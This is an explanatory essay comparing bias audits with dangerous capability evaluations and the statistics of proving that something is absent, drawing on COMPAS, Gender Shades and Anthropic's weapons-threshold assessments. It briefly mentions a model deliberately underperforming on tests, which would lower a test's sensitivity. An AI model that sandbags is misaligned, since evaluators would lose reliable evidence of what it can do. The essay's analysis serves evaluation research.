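# Findings of harm and findings of no danger: bias audits, dangerous capability evaluations and the burden of proof

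## What do bias audits and dangerous capability evaluations each try to show?

A bias audit measures whether an AI system's errors or decisions differ between groups of people. An auditor might check whether hiring software turns down more women than men, or whether a medical risk score works less well for Black patients than for White ones. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon, which is the standard example.

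Academics and journalists did much of the early bias auditing, on products that companies and public bodies were already using. Capability evaluations came later. The companies that build the largest general-purpose models run most of them, before a release, to decide what protections a model needs. The best-known bias audits reported a disparity, whereas after a capability evaluation the developer often reports that the model did not reach some level of danger, then releases it.

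### How a bias audit works

An auditor first has to choose a system, the groups to compare, something to measure and a sample to measure it on. Two well-known studies show how much an audit's results depend on those choices. Both studies tested products of the 2010s, so their numbers don't show how products on sale today perform.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. They grouped the faces by both gender and skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology to separate darker skin from lighter, so that they could look at darker-skinned women separately from women or darker-skinned people in general. For each group, they measured the error rate, the share of faces that the software labelled wrongly.

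The sample took more work. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection of faces that researchers used as a benchmark and 86.2% of another, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. They built their own collection of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a far more even mix. On these faces, the highest error rate of any product was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. IBM's product, which had the 34.7% error rate, still labelled about 88% of all the faces correctly, so the problem was hard to see from its overall score.

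Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' help for any of this. They could submit pictures as any customer could, read the labels and count the mistakes.

The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), needed much more access. It examined software that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the patients with the highest scores qualified automatically. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of roughly 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients from one large hospital, so they could check the scores against how ill the patients actually were.

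Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, so the score did not track need equally well in both groups. The researchers found that this happened because the software predicted health-care costs instead of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the software scored them too low. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

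The software was reasonably good at predicting cost, which is what its makers had built it to do, and it did so about equally well for both groups. An auditor who used cost as the measure would have found very little, and could have reported in good faith that the product showed no racial bias.

### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

Evaluators cannot test a model by having someone build a real weapon with it, so a dangerous capability evaluation has to rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, faced this problem before it launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The two are the same underlying model with different sets of protections. Anthropic had to judge whether that model crossed the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and it judged that the model did not.

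A dangerous capability evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how an AI model would help them. Anthropic calls two of its threat models CB-1 and CB-2. In CB-1, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help from the model in producing a known kind of weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team uses the model to develop a new kind of weapon, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

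Each threat model has a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version released two months earlier, defines CB-2 as the point at which a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now a barrier to novel weapons. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards.) Thresholds can change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

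No single experiment can show whether a model substitutes for a world-leading weapons specialist. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler than the dangerous task they stand in for. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an RNA sequence design problem on which 57 skilled people had already been scored. It also ran red teaming exercises, in which experts in biology and chemical defence played the attacker with the model's help. The experts then rated the model's usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

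In another proxy task, this one defensive, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant pathologists and the other three had general microbiologists. The plant pathologists' teams did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This result comes close to what the CB-2 threshold describes, a model making up for missing expertise. It falls short of the threshold because an ordinary specialist in plant disease is much easier to find than one of the few people who could design a new weapon.

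A low score on tasks like these is informative only if the model performed as well as it could and had decent tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. For the red teaming of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and gave it web search, research tools and time to reason at length. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic thought this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

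The CB-2 assessment still relies heavily on judgement. Two months after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes mixed results from the new system card. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The teams also had operational problems, which Anthropic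 attributed partly to its own products and tools, so the low feasibility scores are slightly weaker evidence of a limit in the model itself.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents closely, agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not said clearly what higher number would have led it to the opposite conclusion. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The outside reviewer MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* had made a related observation about Mythos 5.1, that most of the case rested on the model's failure to supply good strategy, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice when people worked with it. This is sensible to examine, since a team with money and laboratories would presumably notice bad advice less easily than a world-class specialist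 would. But further argument is needed to conclude that the model cannot do these things for anyone because it failed to do them for a particular set of people.

Because of this conclusion, Anthropic did not have to treat the new model as a possible replacement for a world-leading weapons scientist, or add any further protections that would require. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 was released to all users with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

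Anthropic says the safeguards are why it could offer Fable to everyone, so the release did not depend only on the finding that the model was below CB-2. It had kept extra restrictions on sensitive biology for Mythos 5.1, even though it judged that model to be below CB-2 as well, and had done the same for the earlier Mythos 5. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* reasonably infers that companies already make many of their decisions in the grey area below a threshold, and proposes formal warning levels for that area.

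### How the two practices compare

The following table describes what is usual, and there are exceptions to every row.

| | Bias audit | Dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Academics, journalists, or an auditor that a company hires | The developer, with some outside testers |
| Access | Often only the system's outputs; sometimes records of decisions and what came of them | The model itself, including versions without safeguards; outside testers usually get less |
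| Timing | Mostly after deployment | Mostly before release |
| What counts as a result | A measured difference between groups | A judgement on whether the model has reached a threshold |
| What happens by default if nothing turns up | The system stays in use, as it would have without the audit | The developer releases the model under the safeguards it had planned |

Outsiders do take part in capability evaluations, but on the developer's terms. Under an unpaid agreement, METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release (METR, 2026). It used the model's programming interface and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary of its results, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR tested the model's ability to carry out AI research, so its work does not bear on the biology decision.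 Buolamwini and Gebru had less access to the systems they tested than METR, but no company had a say in how they worded their results.

A positive finding is a report that the harm, disparity or capability being tested for was found, and a negative finding is a report that it was not. As with a medical test, "positive" is usually bad news. The 34.7% error rate in *Gender Shades* is a positive finding, and Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 and CB-2 is a negative one. In capability testing, to rule out a capability threshold is to conclude from tests that a model is below it, as Anthropic did with CB-2.

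Some results are neither findings of harm nor findings of no danger. In a simulated influence campaign, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic could have argued for either finding, but it called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones and its targets were simulated people.

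Each practice also produces the other kind of result. Some bias audits clear the system they examine, and some capability evaluations have stopped or limited a release. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, although it admits that it is hard to be fully confident either way, so in this case doubt led to more caution. Outsiders audit systems for bias after release, but developers also test for it beforehand. The system card that reports the virology scores also has a section on one such test, a standard measure of social bias in question answering.

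The last row of the table shows most clearly how the two differ in use. A bias audit that finds nothing seldom changes anything, because the system was already running and nobody had made its use conditional on the audit. A developer that tests a model before release still has to decide whether to release it, and a negative finding becomes part of its published reasons for going ahead. Defenders of the practice say that a developer who looks for danger, reports its methods and releases the model with safeguards has done more than most industries ask of a new product. Critics object that the developer chose the tasks, ran most of the tests and decided what the scores meant. Both arguments are fair, and both sides can be right about Mythos 5.2. They disagree about how much a release decision may rely on a negative finding, and whether such a finding, from an auditor or a developer, justifies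 more than the testing behind it can support.

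## Why is absence harder to show than presence?

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, such as find an exploitable flaw in a particular program. Showing that a model can't do something is harder, because the claim covers every way of asking, every tool that someone might connect to the model and every person who might use it, including people with more skill or patience than the tester. A tester can try only some of these combinations.

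A single success proves that a model can do X, because that is an existential claim. Showing that the model cannot do X is harder because that is a universal claim, covering every possible attempt, and no number of failed attempts can prove it.

### Bugs, swans and unicorns

Programmers ran into this problem long before anyone tested a language model. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a machine at his university that was supposed to multiply any two 27-bit whole numbers correctly. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, but testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Engineers could test only a tiny fraction of the pairs, and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

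He still thought programmers could show a program to be correct, but only by reasoning from its structure. AI developers can do very little of this with a large language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training and not from a design somebody wrote.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some exceptions to Dijkstra's remark. If a function has few possible inputs, a programmer can test all of them. A programmer can also limit the claim to a range of inputs that people care about, or prove that all the inputs in a class behave alike and then test one from each class. Grouping inputs would be very useful for testing AI models, but similar inputs do not reliably produce similar results. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluations, reports that changing the style of brackets or adding a single space can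 shift a model's accuracy by around 5 percentage points. A model that fails on one wording of a request may therefore still succeed on another.

Limiting the claim is more promising. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one test, then 71% on a single attempt when other researchers gave it better supporting software. But they accept that testers could in principle assess how far people might misuse an existing model, if the testers were better than any attacker at getting dangerous help from it. They thought the evaluations of the time fell well short of this.

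Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons narrow the claim in a similar way, because each describes a particular kind of attacker. The claim that a model will not replace a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team is still universal, but testers can at least recruit people who resemble that team.

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the difference between proving and refuting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no number of observations can verify a universal law, but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white ones have been seen. Claims that something exists are instead hard to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place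 does not show that there are none anywhere else.

Someone who believes that a model has a hidden dangerous use can likewise answer every test that finds no danger by saying that the testers looked in the wrong place. This makes the belief hard to refute but does not support it, and Popper distrusted theories that no observation could count against. He also thought that a universal claim earns some credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it, provided that people agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. By this standard, Mowshowitz raised a serious objection when he complained that Anthropic had not said which results would have reversed its conclusion about Mythos 5.2. His objection is better than the complaint that the tests did not cover everything, which is true of all tests.

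### When absence of evidence is evidence

In 1897, Dugald Bell rejected the theory that the sea had once covered the land, because the sea would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found hardly any. Two years earlier, during an argument about glaciers, a fellow geologist had credited him in print with the opposite principle, now a popular slogan, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Matthew Brewer defends arguments from missing traces, even where traces are unlikely to survive, because they give researchers a reason to examine the assumptions behind them, such as how well the evidence would have lasted.

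To argue from ignorance is to conclude that something is false because nobody has shown that it is true. Philosophers since John Locke have usually treated this as a fallacy (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005, *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*). Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, argued that people use such reasoning properly in all kinds of practical matters, although it can also go badly wrong, as in the Salem witch trials. His test is whether someone would have found the evidence if the claim were true.

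*Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) discusses one of Walton's examples, which starts from the premise that nobody has ever proven quintozene, a fungicide, to be harmful to humans. This is a good reason to think quintozene fairly safe if toxicologists have carefully studied people who were exposed to a lot of it. But the premise would also be true if nobody had studied quintozene, and then it would be no reason to think it safe.

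The philosopher Elliott Sober put the point in terms of probability. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out the reasoning in a reply to him, using an expedition that digs for the fossil of an animal intermediate between two species. The expedition is more likely to find such a fossil if the animal existed than if it did not. So it must also be more likely to come back with nothing if the animal did not exist. If *e* stands for finding the fossil and *h* for the animal having existed, then

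P(*e* | *h*) > P(*e* | not *h*) exactly when P(not *e* | *h*) < P(not *e* | not *h*).

If a successful search would support a hypothesis, a failed one is evidence against it, even if only slight. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally. Elliott Sober thought people find it convincing because a failed search is often such weak evidence that ignoring it does little harm.

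This applies only if the search took place as planned. Strevens notes that if the expedition's truck broke down on the way, the failure to find a fossil is no evidence about the animal. A capability evaluation can also break down, as partly happened when Anthropic's teams had operational problems with Mythos 5.2.

### How much a negative finding should change one's mind

The weight of a negative finding depends mainly on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a problem that exists. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and the test has a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that it gives a positive result for 5% of the models that lack the capability.

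Now imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 200 have the capability and 800 do not. The test correctly clears 760 of the 800. With a sensitivity of 60%, it catches 120 of the 200 capable models and misses 80. That makes 840 negative results, and 80 of them, or 9.5%, belong to capable models. With a sensitivity of 95%, the test misses only 10 capable models, and 10 out of 770 is 1.3%. The general formula is

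P(capable | negative) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)],

where *p* is the starting probability, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate.

In both cases the evaluator could truthfully report that the test did not find the capability, but the chance that the model has it anyway is about seven times higher after the weaker test. The starting probability also matters. If the evaluator had started with a probability of 50%, a negative result from the weaker test would have left a 30% chance, which is higher than the 20% that the other evaluator started with.

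The same arithmetic works for positive findings. The table keeps the starting probability at 20% and adds a test that never raises a false alarm.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Chance that the model is capable after a negative result | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 60% | 0% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 95% | 0% | 1.2% | 100% |

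When false alarms are impossible, a positive result is conclusive, however often the test misses what is there. Strevens uses this to explain why fossil hunters treat a find so differently from a failed search. An animal that never existed leaves no fossils, so even a lucky find proves that the animal existed. The weight of a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed, which depends on where the animal lived, whether its remains were of a kind that fossilise and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Experts can disagree widely about that likelihood. They may all agree that the failure counts against the animal's existence but disagree about how much, so they cannot tell whether to give up or keep digging. Strevens therefore suggests reading "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as the claim that it is not *objective* evidence of absence.

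His point applies with some force to tests for dangerous capabilities. Medical researchers can estimate a blood test's sensitivity by trying it on patients they know to be ill. Evaluators do not usually have a model that they know could help design a new weapon, so they have to judge how likely their test is to detect one. A test can have low sensitivity for many reasons, from poor prompts to a model that deliberately underperforms, and two careful evaluators could easily estimate the same test's sensitivity at 60% and 95%.

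### Positive findings need interpretation too

Positive findings are open to doubt too. Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, since the observation may be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach under agreed rules and can later overturn. A model trained on a test's answers could pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Even a real success may not carry over from the test to the outside world, as Barnett and Thiergart also point out.

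A tester can establish a capability from a single case, but a bias auditor can't establish a disparity that way, because a disparity is a difference between rates. One mislabelled photograph of a dark-skinned woman shows that the software makes mistakes, but not that it makes more of them for her group. Chance can also produce a difference. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%.

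Even when a difference is plainly real, people can disagree about whether it amounts to bias. This happened in 2016 with COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported significant racial disparities in the scores. The news organisation had obtained two years of scores through a public records request to Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It then checked which defendants had been arrested for a new offence within two years.

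ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the detailed results, counting any score above 4 as higher risk.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled higher risk, among people not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Share labelled low risk, among people who were rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Share rearrested, among people labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
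| Share of pairs of defendants that the score ranked in the right order | 62.3% | 62.5% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test, because a judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for Black and White defendants with the label. ProPublica's own figures support both its claim about error rates and Northpointe's claim about the label.

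Northpointe could not have met both standards through small improvements to the software, because the two groups had different rates of rearrest. ProPublica's counts give rates of 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for White defendants. At those rates, 514 of 1,000 Black defendants and 394 of 1,000 White defendants would be rearrested. Suppose that, in each group, the software labels 63% of the people who will be rearrested as higher risk, and 61% of its higher-risk labels are correct.

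The software then correctly labels 324 Black and 248 White defendants as higher risk. For 61% of the labels to be right, it must also label 207 Black and 159 White defendants wrongly. But there are only 486 Black defendants who are not rearrested, compared with 606 White ones. The share of them with a wrong label is therefore 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. In symbols,

share wrongly labelled higher risk = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*,

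where *p* is the group's rearrest rate, *v* is the share of higher-risk labels that turn out to be right and *s* is the share of rearrested people who had that label. If *p* differs between two groups while *v* and *s* are the same, the share of wrong labels has to differ too, unless the software never wrongly labels anyone higher risk.

About three-quarters of the gap ProPublica found in wrong higher-risk labels would therefore remain even if the software were even-handed in both respects. This is a strong point for Northpointe, but it doesn't settle what is fair. A man held in jail who would not have reoffended gains nothing from the label being equally reliable for other groups. The rearrest rates are also open to question, because an arrest is not the same as an offence. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in *p* comes from policing.

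ProPublica's data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too large a share of people who had been rearrested, which put the overall rearrest rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting this changes the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, the measure Northpointe preferred, but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica emphasised. Both groups' rearrest rates were also too high, but the measures conflict whenever those rates differ.

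The result also depended on which groups were compared. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, according to ProPublica. That gap is much larger than the four points between Black and White defendants in the table, so by Northpointe's own standard the scores were less fair between the sexes than between the races. Northpointe sold a version designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

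ProPublica also tried to test one innocent explanation, that Black defendants scored higher because they had longer criminal records or were younger. Among people with similar records, ages and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. But unlike Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that the hospital software was predicting costs instead of illness, ProPublica could not trace the difference to a specific design choice.

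Anyone could find the COMPAS disparity in the table, and the dispute was largely about what it meant. Northpointe's reply was in effect a negative finding, and it depended just as much as the original finding on the choice of a measure and a pair of groups. A broader claim that the software was free of bias would also have had to cover all the measures and groups that nobody had checked.

Absence is harder to show than presence partly for a logical reason. One confirmed success shows that a model can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't, however good the tests are. Even so, a good negative finding can be stronger evidence than a mediocre positive one. If two tests both have a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result from one with 95% sensitivity divides the odds that a model is capable by 19, while a positive result from one with 60% sensitivity multiplies them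 by 12. A developer that concludes its model is below a capability threshold is making an estimate of this kind, so it should be able to say roughly how sensitive it thinks its tests were.

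## How much testing does a claim of absence need?

A test's sensitivity depends partly on how many attempts it includes. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, while a tester who makes a thousand will almost certainly see at least one. Once someone has set a maximum acceptable success rate, a tester can calculate how many failed attempts would support the claim that the model's rate is below it.

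### The rule of three

Suppose that a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* attempts in a row all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the highest success rate that the results are still compatible with, at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

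(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. After 100 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failed attempts. The last column of the table shows how often a model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 would have no successes in each test.

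| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound (95% confidence) | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% gives this result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost zero |

Surgeons needed the rule when keyhole surgery became popular. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The results were still compatible with such outcomes in 0.4% of operations for a larger series and 12% for a smaller one.

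Whether 3% is low depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If a model succeeds 3% of the time, someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 harmful answers in a million dangerous requests.

The upper bound is also not the most likely rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a new contrast agent, a substance that makes parts of the body show up on a scan. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction, which leaves an upper bound of 1.8%. But the older agent caused such reactions in about 0.15% of patients, so a doctor had little reason to expect a rate near 1.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include such background knowledge in the calculation, as Bayes' rule does with its starting probability, and that it is better to be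 candid than conservative. A developer could reason in the same way from an earlier model's record, but that record is a weaker guide than the older contrast agent's because a new model is usually more capable than the last one.

Regulators require drug companies to use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. This is tolerable in a safety rule, as long as readers know the figure is an upper limit, not an estimate.

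### What a clean result is worth

Developers often test a model on a standard set of harmful requests and report how many it answered. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the statistics of zero results to eight such test sets, the largest with 2,100 items. Kaur, who works in a security company's research lab, concludes that the sets are large enough to provide useful evidence about common failures but far too small for rare ones.

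If an evaluator is trying to tell whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of requests, seeing none in 520 requests raises the odds in favour of the lower rate about 14-fold. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3, because even a model with the higher rate would probably give no harmful answers in 520 requests.

In the 1% case, even a single harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because the worse model would give about five on average. Kaur's calculation is about how often a model fails, so it suits a safeguard known to be imperfect. Whether a model can do something at all is a very different question, because one reproducible success is enough to settle it.

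The amount of testing should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who starts out thinking the worse and better rates are equally likely, and who considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as delaying the better one. This regulator would need 915 clean results to approve a release if the worse rate were 1%, 9,204 if it were 0.1%, and 92,097 if it were 0.01%.

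These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and test requests often aren't. Authors of test sets tend to write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians estimate the effect on precision by dividing the number of requests by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of requests in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. With 25 requests to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 requests are worth roughly 153 independent ones.

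Kaur found a related problem in the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 requests produced a response more harmful than a refusal. But it sampled five responses to each request, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Readers could therefore estimate the share of requests that sometimes produced a harmful response (95% interval: 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

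A skilled attacker who adapts to each refusal can reveal much more than a fixed list of requests. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 requests to match this when the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one attempt, however many messages the attacker sends, because each message depends on the answers before it. The 90% figure needs evidence, such as results from running the same campaign against a model already known to be dangerous.

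### Absence as a hypothesis to test

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats a claim of absence as a one-sided statistical test. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at or above some threshold, and rejects this assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold, 299 attempts are enough if the model fails all of them.

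A test that small can fail to clear a model that really is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in 299 attempts about a quarter of the time, and the tester could not rule out 1%. The power of a study is the probability that it will show what it set out to show, if that is true, so here the power is 74%. If the tester instead makes 473 attempts and allows one success, the risk of wrongly clearing a model stays at 5% and the power rises to 92%. Allowing a success makes sense only when the claim is about a rate. If a single success would be a disaster, or would prove that the model has the capability, the tester can't discount it.

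Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a method in which the tester reviews results as they come in and stops once they are clear enough. This takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. Testing for several capabilities increases the number of attempts needed for each. A developer that wants at most a 5% risk of any false clearance across ten capabilities can allow each one a risk of 0.5%. At a threshold of 1%, each capability then needs 528 failed attempts instead of 299.

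Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims made for them. The tests were too small to support those claims, but this doesn't show that the models were dangerous.

Exercises with human participants are smaller still, because they are expensive to run. Sixteen people took part in the bacteriophage scenario that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.2. If all 16 people in such an exercise worked separately and failed, the upper bound on the success rate of similar people would still be 17%. Anthropic therefore has to rely on graders' opinions of how good the work was and why it fell short. These opinions can be more informative than a count of failures, but they don't provide an upper bound on the success rate.

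### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Some capability evaluations compare people who have access to an AI model with people who don't. A negative finding is usually that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. By convention, this means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than 5% of the time.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against reading a nonsignificant result as proof that two treatments work equally well. In one of their examples, a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile had existed, the trial would have had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. A conventional test has the same chance of producing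 one when no difference exists, so the nonsignificant result was almost no evidence against a worthwhile difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect can do damage. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had shown a statistically significant reduction in deaths, but when researchers pooled all 24, the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the individual results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase, the main drug in the trials.

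### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public experiment of this kind on AI and hands-on biology had the same difficulty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the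 results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

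Hong and colleagues had planned for a larger difference and much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be harder than they or their expert advisers expected. At the completion rate they observed without AI, the study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It would therefore probably have reported no significant difference even if AI had almost doubled the number of novices who finished. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%.

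Other results in the same trial suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across all the tasks, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis, but it uses much more of the data.

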